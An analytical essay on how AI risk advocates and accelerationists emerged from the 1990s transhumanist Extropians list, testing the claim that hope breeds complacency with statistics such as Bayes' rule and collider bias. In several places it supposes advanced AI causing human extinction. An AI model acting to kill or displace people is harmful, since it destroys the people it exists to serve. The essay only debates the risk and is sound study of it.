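# What the split between AI risk advocates and accelerationists can show about hope and complacency

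## How the two camps came from one movement

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of human minds and bodies. In the 1990s, many transhumanists argued on internet mailing lists about life extension, molecular machines, artificial intelligence and freezing the dead for later revival. Some of today's best-known advocates of caution about AI came from those lists, and so did some of the people who want AI built faster. The two groups hoped for broadly the same future, but they now disagree about whether AI, a central part of it, will kill everyone.

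On 9 January 2026 four veterans of the most influential list, the Extropians list, debated the matter online. Giulio Prisco, who belonged to the same circle and openly sides with the builders, described the debate in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, once an enthusiast for superhuman AI, argued that building it with today's opaque methods would end in human extinction. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would stand ready to bomb data centres in countries that did not comply. Max More stressed the harm of going without advanced AI, arguing that everyone alive is already dying of ageing and that AI could help. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer, said "We're not aligned" of friends she had known for decades.

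Yudkowsky is a risk advocate, someone who publicly argues that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster and calls for caution. Accelerationists argue for developing advanced AI as fast as possible. Some observers think the two camps' common origin proves that hope for a transformed future makes people discount danger, while others think it proves that such hope does not. Either reading depends on who was in the movement, when they were in it, and where they went afterwards.

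### From the Extropians to e/acc

People in these circles combined enthusiasm for new technology with caution about it before AI became their main topic. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published the first book-length account of molecular manufacturing, the idea of building things atom by atom. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for the technology and work towards its safe use, according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in much of the history he tells. In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow, then graduate students in California, published the first issue of *Extropy*, a magazine named for a made-up opposite of entropy. They started the email list in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992.

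Hope was part of what the institute advertised. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) reproduces the five principles More had settled on by the early 1990s. One was "dynamic optimism", which More explained as positive expectations that fuel action and contrasted with both blind faith and pessimism. Another was "spontaneous order", a libertarian trust in markets over states. James Hughes, a sociologist, also reported that when list members discussed possible catastrophes, they generally dismissed them as easy to fix or justified by the rewards. His report is contemporary evidence of something like complacency and deserves some weight, but he was also campaigning against the libertarian wing at the time and gave no count of messages to support it.

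The idea that later divided these people most sharply is the technological singularity, the point at which self-improving machines radically change human life within a very short time. The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in 1965. A machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern name and did much to popularize it. *The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Anyone who followed the subject in the 1990s would have known that it might go badly.

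In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, a regular on the Extropians list, tried to get people to examine the claim properly. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) describes how he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open argument followed on the list that September. The invitees included Bostrom, More, the futurist Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky, who was still a teenager, as well as physicists, novelists and economists from outside the movement. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are now the best known of the 34 for warnings about AI, while More argues from the other side. Few of the rest are publicly associated with either camp, and several died before the present quarrel began.

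Also in 1998, Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. (Hughes dates it to 1997, but Bostrom's *Announcement* (1998) to fellow transhumanists, dated 2 February 1998, gives the year as 1998.) They wanted it to be open to every political view and respectable in universities. In its mission statement, the association promised to raise awareness of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies it promoted. By the mid-2000s it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. A central concept of the risk advocates first appeared in its journal. In a paper published there in 2002, Bostrom put forward the term existential risk, meaning a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its future.

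More organisations followed, with different aims. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI, then changed his mind about the danger. In 2001 Vita-More announced a political coalition to defend new technology against critics ranging from Greenpeace to Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about AI and nanotechnology. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank for the ethical use of enhancement technology, followed in 2004. According to Keep and Douglas's *The Origin of Tech Species*, the Extropy Institute had closed by 2006, after its leaders decided that they had achieved its goals. In 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a website about reasoning well. The community around it and related blogs, known as the rationalists, took over much of the old lists' discussion of AI.

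Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, came much later and by a different route. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, it grew out of a corner of technology Twitter, and a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022. Its central text, Jezos' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from the physical claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up free energy. On this account, life does this well, intelligence does it better, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that does it at the scale of a civilisation. Jezos argues that central control reduces the variety such a system needs to adapt, so governments should leave AI to the market. He gives no real argument that people ought to do what the universe favours, beyond a call to follow its "will".

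### Who belongs to which camp

Among risk advocates, Yudkowsky and Bostrom have undisputed transhumanist pasts. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, Max More named both as participants in the Extropian community. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who backed public warnings about AI in 2023, came from academic machine learning and have no documented history in transhumanism. It is therefore harder to treat the caution camp as a branch of the old movement, because a good part of the camp's public authority now comes from people who were apparently never in that movement.

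The accelerationist side is mixed as well. Perry Metzger, a computer scientist, was a staunch Extropian from the early days and, CryptoCoinsNews reported, has called himself a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist". He chairs Alliance for the Future, a Washington lobby group that set out to oppose what it calls an escalating panic around AI. Prisco encountered the Extropian philosophy in the 1990s and has called himself an extropian ever since. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023), he wrote that e/acc gave him similar vibes, and that he had looked for reasons to refuse the label but had so far found none. More is harder to place. He stresses the harm of delay, but he has his own philosophy and did not need one from e/acc.

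In late 2023 *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos, the founder of e/acc, as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer who also sits on the board of Metzger's alliance. No record places Verdon in the earlier movement. The name of his company, Extropic, echoes the old magazine, but that is weak evidence that he was a member. There is also no record of the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan in the earlier movement. Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* lists both as supporters of e/acc. Prospect noted that Andreessen has adopted the label "TESCREAList", from a disputed acronym that critics coined for transhumanism and related ideas, but his adopting it in 2023 does not show that he took part in the movement's mailing lists.

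Verdon also distinguished his ideas from transhumanism, writing as Jezos that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence, unlike transhumanists, whose outlook he found too centred on humans. He overstated the contrast. The roboticist Hans Moravec, keynote speaker at the Extropy Institute's first conference in 1994, told his audience that robots would inevitably supersede people. Hughes quotes him elsewhere comparing those left behind to the spent stage of a rocket. Still, the hope of living for a thousand years differs from the hope that intelligence of some kind will fill the galaxy, and the old movement contained both.

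That difference complicates the measure people most often use to compare the camps, p(doom), which is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Yudkowsky's is close to 100 percent. Currier's excerpt from *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a *New York Times* profile, opens with him telling the reporter of a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, told Dodds that many people in e/acc either disbelieve in the threat of extinction "or think that it's okay". Someone who accepts the replacement of biological humans by machines is therefore not necessarily underestimating a danger, since he may think it as likely as Yudkowsky does but not consider it a disaster.

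### The people the two-camp picture omits

Most transhumanists became neither risk advocates nor accelerationists, and many never accepted the premise that both camps share, that AI is about to transform everything. In the mid-2000s, Bostrom reported that some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others thought that progress in AI would probably never bring any very sudden and dramatic change. In the 1998 discussion, More accepted that human-level AI was achievable but questioned whether it would lead immediately to superhuman intelligence, a position Yudkowsky quoted and answered in *Singularity Analysis*. More was still making the case in 2025, with essays in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, called "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity". He may be calm about AI because he expects no sudden leap, whatever he hopes for.

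Hanson held a similar view. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued at length online over whether AI systems would be able to improve themselves very quickly, which Hanson doubted. Their book collecting the exchange includes a post by Hanson titled "We Agree: Get Froze". Both men favoured cryonics, the freezing of the newly dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Sharing this strongly transhumanist hope did not bring their forecasts about AI closer together.

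Another group of transhumanists, on the political left and later known as technoprogressives, wanted new technology and wanted governments to regulate it. Hughes, their leading organiser, argued in 2002 that the movement would stay small unless it gave up its anarcho-capitalist roots and let the state deal with the safety, effectiveness and fair distribution of enhancement technologies. His view had support in the movement, since the World Transhumanist Association elected him its secretary. David Wood, who chairs the London Futurists, is close to this group today. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, he defends the word transhumanism and expects technology to bring either global destruction or a "paradise-like sustainable superabundance". He combines this great hope with caution, and *An audacious singularity analogy* (Wood, 2025) argues that people must hear about the real dangers of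 the bad outcome if the good one is to become more likely.

For many others in the movement AI was a side issue, so a history of the argument over AI covers only part of what transhumanists did. Pearce devoted himself to a programme for abolishing suffering in humans and animals through drugs and genetic engineering, and More spent a decade running a leading cryonics organisation. *The Techno-centred Imagination* (MacFarlane, 2018), a doctoral thesis based on 24 months of fieldwork among advocates of human enhancement, describes transhumanist political parties, life-extension campaigns and religious groups.

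Other people drifted away from the movement. The Extropian lists attracted thousands of subscribers in their first decade, by Hughes's account, but the histories name perhaps a few dozen. Hughes described a sizeable group who sympathised with transhumanism but were alienated by the list's abusive tone, including women who left over its adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argument. In his comment at Roots of Progress, More described members who left contentedly, going on to practical work that Extropian ideas had inspired and no longer using the name. What most of those who left now think about AI is unknown. They may have lost their hope, or kept it and lost interest in discussing it.

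Definitions of transhumanism can also exclude people from the movement. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, an academic study, suggests that anyone who judged the dangers of enhancement technology greater than its benefits would seem to contravene transhumanist ideology. Prisco described the January 2026 debate as a growing tension between "doomers" and transhumanists, which puts Yudkowsky outside the movement he came from. If members stop counting as transhumanists once they become alarmed, those who remain will look complacent however the whole group responded to the evidence. It makes more sense to classify people by what they believed when they were on the lists.

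The quarrel over this history is about motive. Hope means wanting a good outcome from advanced technology and thinking it attainable, whereas optimism means thinking it likely. Complacency means giving a danger less probability, or less effort, than one's evidence warrants. The supposed link between hope and complacency is motivated reasoning, the habit of reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true and then finding grounds for it. This could explain the views of Metzger and Prisco, but both are also committed libertarians who would probably oppose AI regulation whatever they hoped for. Their politics is therefore a possible confound, another cause that would produce the same pattern. Yudkowsky came from the same list, with its libertarian majority and official optimism, and ended up asking governments to shut AI work down. The record shows what these people concluded and roughly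 when, but it is unclear how much it can reveal about why.

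## The argument from the split to people's motives

Both readings of this history become easier to check once someone writes out the steps. The complacency argument has four premises:

1. Accelerationists and risk advocates began with the same hope for a future transformed by technology.
2. Accelerationists kept that hope, while risk advocates lost it.
3. Accelerationists give the danger of AI less weight than their evidence warrants, and risk advocates do not.
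4. No other difference between the camps explains why accelerationists worry less.

Its conclusion is that hope makes people complacent. The counterexample argument has three premises and the opposite conclusion, that hope does not make people complacent:

1. The transhumanist lists of the 1990s were among the most hopeful circles anywhere about advanced technology.
2. Some of the people now most alarmed about AI came from those lists.
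3. If hope made people complacent, such a circle would not have produced them.

Writers usually give only part of either argument. *Focusing on longevity research*, a post on LessWrong, claims that people want superhuman AI as soon as possible because they are terrified of death and feel they have nothing to lose. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes a sceptic who called AI safety proposals "a non-solution to a non-problem". The same sceptic objected that if AI were comparable to nuclear war, international bans would be justified, and these would put technological immortality out of reach. That objection is consistent with wishful thinking, but someone who had decided on other grounds that AI was safe would have just as much reason to make it.

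On the other side, some risk advocates say they love technology as much as any accelerationist. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes two of them. When someone on Twitter asked whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the term for that was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. Both men had reason to sound friendly to technologists, so their remarks are modest evidence of what they feel. But the remarks do show that risk advocates see no contradiction between hope about technology and alarm about AI.

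### Whether the camps share a hope

The fullest case for a shared hope comes from critics of both camps. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) asked why so many organisations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or exceed people at almost any intellectual task. Their answer was a cluster of ideas they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism; its offshoots Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism; rationalism; effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time; and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about who funds whom, and histories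 of eugenics, the movement from which they think the whole cluster descends.

Their thesis is strongest as an explanation of why anyone set out to build AGI. Torres grants in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Microsoft and Google want profit, but argues that a vision of immortality, abundance and settlement of the universe mattered just as much. The early history of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, gives this some support. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, also co-founded and funded two organisations that study existential risk. In an interview with Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres said that Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, had received $100,000 from the Canadian Singularity Institute after finishing his doctorate.

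Torres extends the account to e/acc and calls its quarrel with the risk advocates a "family dispute". Torres suggests that on a map of ideologies five feet square, accelerationism and effective altruism would be about an inch apart, and both would be some three feet from AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, warned that technological stagnation could raise the risk of extinction, and Verdon similarly wrote that stagnation is far more dangerous than growth. Both camps want a civilisation that spreads through space and uses vastly more energy than ours.

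The main reply is that Gebru and Torres treat the premises of a debate as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can disagree as they do only because they share assumptions, such as that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours can and should spread to the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise share a belief in elections and free speech, which a medieval peasant would notice before their differences. But an effective altruist can accept the arguments about dangerous AI and reject transhumanism, and Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) similarly distinguishes the general concept of AI safety from one particular conception of it, in which AGI has a grand place in human history.

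Torres has conceded part of this. When Sirius, a former editor of a transhumanist magazine, doubted that most people in Silicon Valley boardrooms believed in trillions of future people, Torres agreed that many would not use the word transhumanism, but had a "strong suspicion" that the general outlook was "the water that these people swim in". Torres also said that the acronym was meant to point to the worst aspects of these movements, because those had become the most influential. That is a reasonable aim for a critic, but readers cannot infer what the typical member wants from a label designed to pick out the worst and most influential cases. Later writers still rely on the thesis. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, uses it to describe the roots of the whole field.

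The evidence for a shared hope is therefore good for a few prominent people and weak for everyone else. Verdon and Andreessen have no known history in the old movement, so at most they took up its ideas later, which weakens the claim that the two camps began together. The complacency argument's claim that the risk advocates lost their hope is even weaker. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough must survive to repopulate the Earth, since then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres, who quotes this with horror, also told Sirius that Yudkowsky wants to live forever. If both camps have kept the hope, hope alone cannot explain why only one of them is calm.

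The two camps differ in optimism. Yudkowsky still wants the transformed future but thinks people will probably die before they reach it. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", and Andreessen says AI will not destroy the world and may save it. Their optimism hardly explains why they discount the danger, because thinking a good outcome very likely already includes thinking a catastrophe unlikely. A more interesting claim is that wanting the good outcome pushed them towards thinking it likely. Supporting that claim would require evidence that their wishes shaped their estimates, which a comparison of the two camps today cannot provide.

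Hope could also have the opposite effect. People who expect an immense future have more to lose from extinction than people who expect more of the same. In Torres's account, Bostrom's early definition of existential risk centered on the loss of a posthuman future, whereas earlier writers had focused on the deaths of everyone alive. Suppose, as a simplification, that the future could hold 10²³ lives, which Bostrom has treated as an underestimate. Cutting the probability of extinction by one part in a trillion would then save 100 billion lives in expectation, more than ten times the number of people now living. A hopeful person would therefore have a reason to work very hard against a danger, even with no reason to think it more probable.

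### Belief, effort and the price of delay

A person is complacent in belief if they put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent when their evidence supports 20 percent. Someone who accepts the 20 percent but does less about it than their own standards require is complacent in action. Observers often infer complacency in belief from complacency in action. For example, they conclude that a person campaigning against a pause in AI development must think AI is safe.

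That inference fails whenever someone thinks the pause would cost too much. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two sample trades. Its author would accept a one-year delay in AI for a cut of ten percentage points in the probability of extinction, but would refuse a ten-year delay for a cut of one point, because people would die in the meantime of diseases that AI might have cured. With about 8 billion people alive, ten points are worth 800 million lives in expectation, and one point is worth 80 million. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the shorter delay would cost at most 60 million lives and the longer one at most 600 million. (The author's own figure for a decade, nearly a billion, looks too high.)

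The refusal to wait ten years depends on how good AI would be at medicine. If AI could prevent fewer than about 13 percent of those 600 million deaths, the delay would save more people than it killed. The refusal also depends on leaving out future generations. The essay defends this by arguing that AI systems that killed us would probably build a civilisation of their own, so extinction would be a disaster for 8 billion people but would not leave the universe empty. A reader may find this cold or mistaken, but the author has clearly thought about the danger and has said how many deaths would be too many to accept for reducing it.

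The essay is still an imperfect example, because its author also thinks extinction is very unlikely and doubts that delay would make it less so. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is a better one. It compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ageing and death. It finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting if only the interests of people who already exist are counted. In an invented example, a woman expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence, and 400 with it if all goes well. A launch with a 90 percent risk of killing her would leave her expected lifespan unchanged, and one with a lower risk would increase it.

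*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out the implications of one moral view. Bostrom warned in a note at the top of the online version that he had left out other important factors, and a reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion, apparently his, says he would not argue that this view is the correct one. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Anyone who acted on the calculation would be gambling with the lives of billions of people who had not agreed to it, and might fairly be called reckless, but a person who accepts a high chance of catastrophe and says so is not complacent.

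*Saying the quiet part out loud*, an anonymous LessWrong post, is equally frank. It considers a wish to balance caution and recklessness so that AGI arrives at the last moment that would still save the writer and those close to them. The hope of personal survival clearly affects how much delay the writer wants, but the writer still takes the danger seriously. The "nothing to lose" attitude is also better described this way than as wishful thinking, because people who believe that ageing will kill them anyway can reasonably take larger risks to escape it.

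Other accelerationists object to the remedy. Torres describes most of them as libertarians who would say that markets are the best protection even if AGI does threaten extinction, since a dangerous system would face a thousand good ones. Torres compares this to the National Rifle Association's case for arming good people against bad ones. A different objection, in the essay on longtermism, is that societies made aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics safer by using them widely and fixing what went wrong, so halting AI would mostly stop people from fixing its problems. These arguments may fail, but someone who finds them convincing can oppose regulation at almost any p(doom).

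The remaining claim, that accelerationists are complacent in belief, requires a standard for what the evidence warrants. Forecasters can compare their predictions of rain with the weather over many days, but nobody can check predictions of human extinction this way. Verdon's "zero or near zero" is the easiest to fault, because such confidence needs very strong evidence and his physical theory of civilisation offers none about whether a given AI would harm people. Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent needs nearly as much evidence. An accelerationist who says 5 percent is harder to fault, because informed people's estimates differ by more than 5 percentage points.

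One of the clearest reports of hope making people dismiss a danger is about climate change. Torres, who once worked among researchers on existential risk, recalled telling colleagues that climate change was a much bigger problem than they thought. They replied, in effect, that they would invent AGI and it would work out what to do. Torres has since become a fierce critic of the field, so this recollection deserves some caution. If it is accurate, people with the same hope were alarmed about one danger and calm about another, which a general verdict on whether hope makes people complacent would miss.

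### From camps to individual people

Even if accelerationists were more hopeful on average than risk advocates, and less worried than they should be, it would not follow that hope lowers an individual's concern. Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures about groups is called ecological inference, and the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed in 1950 that it can get even the direction of a relationship wrong. Using the 1930 United States census, he compared each state's proportion of foreign-born residents with its illiteracy rate. The correlation was about −0.53, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Among individuals the correlation was about +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than the native-born. The two results differ because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate.

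The same thing could happen with hope and worry about AI. The scores below are invented.

| Person | Camp | Hope (0–10) | P(doom) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Accelerationist | 7 | 2% |
| B | Accelerationist | 8 | 5% |
| C | Accelerationist | 9 | 8% |
| D | Risk advocate | 4 | 60% |
| E | Risk advocate | 5 | 70% |
| F | Risk advocate | 6 | 80% |

Within each camp, the more hopeful people are more worried, but someone who saw only the camps' averages would conclude that hope goes with calm. The accelerationists average 8 for hope and 5 percent for p(doom), while the risk advocates average 5 and 70 percent. Something other than hope, perhaps politics or how quickly people expect AI to improve, would have to account for the gap between the camps. The problem is especially bad with only two groups, because any two points lie on a straight line. Any two traits on which the camps' averages differ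 will therefore appear perfectly correlated.

The counterexample argument fails for a different reason, which is that a tendency can have exceptions. Suppose 2,000 people joined the old lists, and one in ten would have become alarmed about AI if they had not been hopeful. If hope halved that chance, 100 of them would still have become alarmed, far more than the handful of people cited in the argument. The examples of Yudkowsky and Bostrom refute the claim that hope always makes people complacent, which hardly anyone believes, but they cannot show that hope has no effect. Showing that would require comparing the two men with people who heard the same arguments about AI equally early but had less hope. Such people are hard to find, because hope was often what brought people to the lists.

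### How much the split should change anyone's mind

The history might still be some evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much. The rule multiplies a person's odds on a hypothesis before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that hope tends to blind people to the danger of AI, and the evidence is that the movement split.

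Suppose that a split like this had a probability of 0.6 if hope blinds people and 0.5 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. Someone who began with even odds, a probability of 50 percent, ends with odds of 1.2 to 1:

0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.545

So the split moves this person from 50 percent to about 55. Someone who began at 80 percent would move to about 83, and someone who began at 20 percent to about 23, so those two would still disagree almost as much as before. Moving from 50 percent to 95 takes a likelihood ratio of 19, which would require 17 independent histories as informative as this one, and transhumanism has only one history.

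Nobody has measured the 0.6 or the 0.5, and a reader could choose other figures, but figures that are far apart would be hard to defend. A split is likely if hope blinds people, because some will be more susceptible than others. It is also likely if hope has no such effect, because hundreds of argumentative people had to form opinions about an unprecedented technology with little evidence, and they already disagreed about markets, governments and how suddenly machines could improve. A reader who thought a split slightly more likely without the blinding effect could swap the two numbers and would end up about 45 percent confident that hope blinds people. Records showing that particular people lowered their estimates of the danger as their hopes rose, with no new argument or discovery in between, would be stronger evidence, because they would be much more probable if hope blinds people than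 if it does not.

### Why a motive would not settle whether AI is dangerous

Even if it were proved that hope had shaped the accelerationists' views, those views could still be true. A man may believe that his tumour is harmless because he cannot bear the alternative, and the biopsy may still show that he is right. Concluding that a belief is false because of someone's motive for holding it is a mistake usually called the genetic fallacy, and people have made it about both camps. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* describes critics who accused Elon Musk of raising the alarm about AI to increase sales or win a technological race. The survey answers that Musk had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before the critics made the charge. His donation is some evidence that he was sincere, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

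Motives matter when a listener has only someone's word to go on. If Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, would have called AI safe whether or not it was, then his saying so has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not make the listener think AI is either safer or more dangerous. Similarly, a thousand people who share a belief because they share a wish provide little more evidence than one of them would. This also applies to any risk advocates who became alarmed out of loyalty to friends.

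Motives are also a poor guide to the policies people support. Torres rejects the transhumanist future and regards both camps as dangerous, but Brennan points out that Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky wants humanity to reach the stars, yet his view on that question is much closer to Torres's than to those of his old friends from the Extropians list. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, since anyone who thought AI might kill everyone within 30 years would worry about it more than about the climate. This goes a little too far, because people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how much future generations count or whether replacement by machines would be a disaster. But people can directly examine whether aeroplanes are a good model for making AI safe. Risk advocates answer that engineers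 learned from crashes because other people were left alive to study them, and that a superhuman AI might leave no one alive.

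## Who joins, and who gets noticed

People found the Extropians list, liked what they read and stayed, and years later journalists and historians picked out a few of them to write about. Selection is any process that decides who enters a group, a sample or public view in a way related to the question under study. It can hide a real effect of hope on people's sense of danger, or make one appear where none exists.

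### Too little variation in hope

To find out what hope does, researchers have to compare people who have more of it with people who have less. The old mailing lists offered few such comparisons, because someone who thought in 1995 that ageing was natural and intelligent machines were a fantasy had little reason to join a list about both. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies would suggest that lung cancer was genetic. Smoking would still cause most of the cases, but it could not explain why only some people fell ill.

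The loss of information can be large even when hope varies a little. Suppose that the correlation between hope and alarm about AI is −0.5 in the general population, so that more hopeful people tend to be less alarmed. Suppose also that only hope affects who joins a list, and that its standard deviation among members is a quarter of what it is in the population. If r is the correlation in the population and u is the ratio of the two standard deviations, the correlation among members is:

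r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²) = −0.125 ÷ 0.875 ≈ −0.14

The formula assumes that alarm falls in a straight line as hope rises, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. An extra point of hope lowers alarm by the same amount in the population and among members, but among members this effect is very small compared with other influences on alarm. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a researcher would need about 30 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation in the population, and nearly 400 for the same chance among members.

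Finding no link between hope and calm on the old lists would therefore be poor evidence that hope is harmless. The counterexample argument has a related weakness. If everyone on the lists was very hopeful, Yudkowsky and More must disagree about danger for some other reason, such as how suddenly each expects machines to improve. But hope could still have lowered everyone's alarm, including Yudkowsky's, and no comparison among the members would reveal it.

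How badly this affects the history depends on how much the members' hopes varied. They probably varied more than the institute's official optimism suggests, since some members wanted to live for a thousand years and others were content for machines to replace them. The problem is easier to see in a recent audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that, of the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the talk, 93 percent already agreed before it that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96 percent agreed afterwards.

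Only about six of these people had not agreed with the statement at the start, so the event could show very little about why people accept or reject it. Harvard undergraduates would be a better group for studying that question, since about 40 percent of them agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey. Similarly, anyone studying hope would want to add people who have little of it, but those people would also differ from transhumanists in other ways, including politics and knowledge of computers.

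### How joining can create a link

Selection can also make two unrelated traits look linked. When two things both influence a third, statisticians call the third a collider, and looking only at people who share one value of it can produce a false association. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) gives the example of a party after which some guests develop a fever. Some ate a tainted sandwich, some already had flu, and the two are unrelated. But any feverish guest who avoided the sandwiches must have had flu, so among the feverish guests, tainted food appears to protect against flu.

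Joining a movement can have the same effect. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 20 percent are hopeful about advanced technology and 20 percent are alarmed about it, and the two traits are independent. A quarter of the people with at least one trait join a movement where they can discuss what excites or frightens them, as do 1 percent of those with neither.

| Traits | Population | Chance of joining | Members |
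|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopeful and alarmed | 400 | 25% | 100 |
| Only hopeful | 1,600 | 25% | 400 |
| Only alarmed | 1,600 | 25% | 400 |
| Neither | 6,400 | 1% | 64 |

In the whole population, 20 percent of hopeful people and 20 percent of everyone else are alarmed. Among members, 100 of the 500 hopeful people are alarmed (20 percent), compared with 400 of the 464 who are not hopeful (86 percent). The gap appears because hardly anyone joins without being hopeful or alarmed, so a member who lacks hope has usually come because of alarm. Someone who surveyed only the members might well mistake this gap for evidence that hope makes people complacent.

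Nguyen and colleagues derive a formula for the size of this distortion. It uses the odds ratio, which divides the odds that a hopeful person is alarmed by the odds that anyone else is, and which equals 1 when the traits are unrelated. If they are unrelated in the population, the odds ratio among members depends only on the chances of joining:

(neither trait × both traits) ÷ (only hopeful × only alarmed) = (0.01 × 0.25) ÷ (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.04

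Hopeful members' odds of being alarmed are therefore one twenty-fifth of other members' odds. The formula does not include the percentages of hopeful and alarmed people in the population, so the odds ratio would be just as misleading if alarm were rare.

A different pattern of joining can remove the false link or reverse it. Suppose either trait alone raises the chance of joining from 1 percent to 5 percent. If 25 percent of people with both traits join, the odds ratio is 1 and the distortion disappears. If half of them join, 71 percent of hopeful members are alarmed, compared with 56 percent of other members, and an observer might conclude that hope makes people vigilant. The problem is often called Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using diabetes and gallbladder inflammation among hospital patients. In his example too, the false link can run in either direction,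 depending on how patients enter the sample.

Which pattern fits the transhumanists is a matter of judgement, and the answer has probably changed over time. In the 1990s, someone who feared new technology and hoped for nothing from it would hardly have joined a list devoted to "dynamic optimism". Someone who felt both hope and fear might have joined eagerly, since a coming singularity was both exciting and frightening. This selection makes hope and alarm look more compatible than they are, which favours the counterexample argument. Many people join today's forums on AI risk simply because they are worried, which is closer to the pattern in the table and favours the complacency argument. A historian studying the early lists and a pollster surveying a present-day forum could therefore reach opposite conclusions about hope, even if it had no effect in either period.

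Anyone who knew people's chances of joining could correct for this. In the table, each member with at least one trait represents four people in the population and each member with neither represents 100, so counting them that many times restores the original 10,000. But nobody knows the chances of joining for the Extropians list, because that would require knowing who heard of it and didn't join.

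The Harvard audience may be a real case of the same distortion. Before the talk, Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between people's familiarity with the arguments for AI risk and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Perhaps learning about the arguments doesn't affect people's estimates. Another possibility is that familiarity and worry each bring people to such a talk, in which case those who came knowing little would be more worried than most people who know little. The audience might then show no link between familiarity and worry even if the general public does.

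### Strong views and public attention

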